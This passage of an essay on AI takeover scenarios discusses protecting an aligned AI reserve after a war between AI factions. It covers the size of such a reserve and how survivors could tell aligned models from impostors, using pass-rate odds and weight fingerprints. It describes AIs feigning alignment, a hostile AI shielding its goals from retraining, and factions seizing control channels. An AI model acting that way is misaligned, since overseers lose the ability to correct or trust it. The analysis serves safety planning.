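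Keeping such an AI under human control can make it harder to protect from attack, because a faction could try to seize any channel people use to stop or redirect it. Vermeer's rogue AI might seize the off switch of the digital vermin in the same way. Requiring several people to confirm an order would make seizure harder, but the war might kill some of the people needed to confirm it.

The aligned AI would also need protected hardware with its own power supply, spare parts, and people or robots able to act on its advice. The shielding that makes an electromagnetic pulse unreliable against a rogue AI could protect this reserve too. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI systems and the industry around them more resilient, so that it can avoid disaster and keep its options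 open however the technology develops. Their strategy does not depend on winning or slowing the race to advanced AI.

The size of the reserve needed depends on how evenly matched the factions are. A reserve with a strength of 8 could beat a faction that had fallen from 100 to 5, but it would probably lose to one that still had 31. Under Lanchester's square law, a faction of 100 would have about 31 left after beating one of 95. A larger reserve would be safer after the war but easier for the factions to notice and destroy before it.

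Finally, survivors would need to tell an aligned AI from one pretending to be aligned. In the scenario, Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other for a week, running hundreds of experiments and drawing on both AIs' memories and logs, but the results are inconclusive. The official report concludes that if either AI is hostile, it could probably protect its goals from further training, so the developers would have to start again with a new model. Survivors could not train a new model with a damaged data centre and a few months.

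The proportion of impostors would matter as much as the quality of the test. Suppose a test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 30% of misaligned ones. If half the AIs that people test are aligned, one that passes has a 75% chance of being aligned. After a war, both factions might send survivors many helpful-looking AIs. If only one in ten of those were aligned, the chance would fall to 25%.

Survivors could avoid much of this problem by using a model that people had tested before the war. They cannot read a model's goals from its weights, but they can easily check that a file is an exact copy. The model's developers could publish a short digital fingerprint of the weights, and several groups could keep it on paper. Any survivor with a simple, trustworthy computer could then confirm that a disk held the tested model and not a faction's altered version. The fingerprint would not help if the original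 model had deceived its testers.
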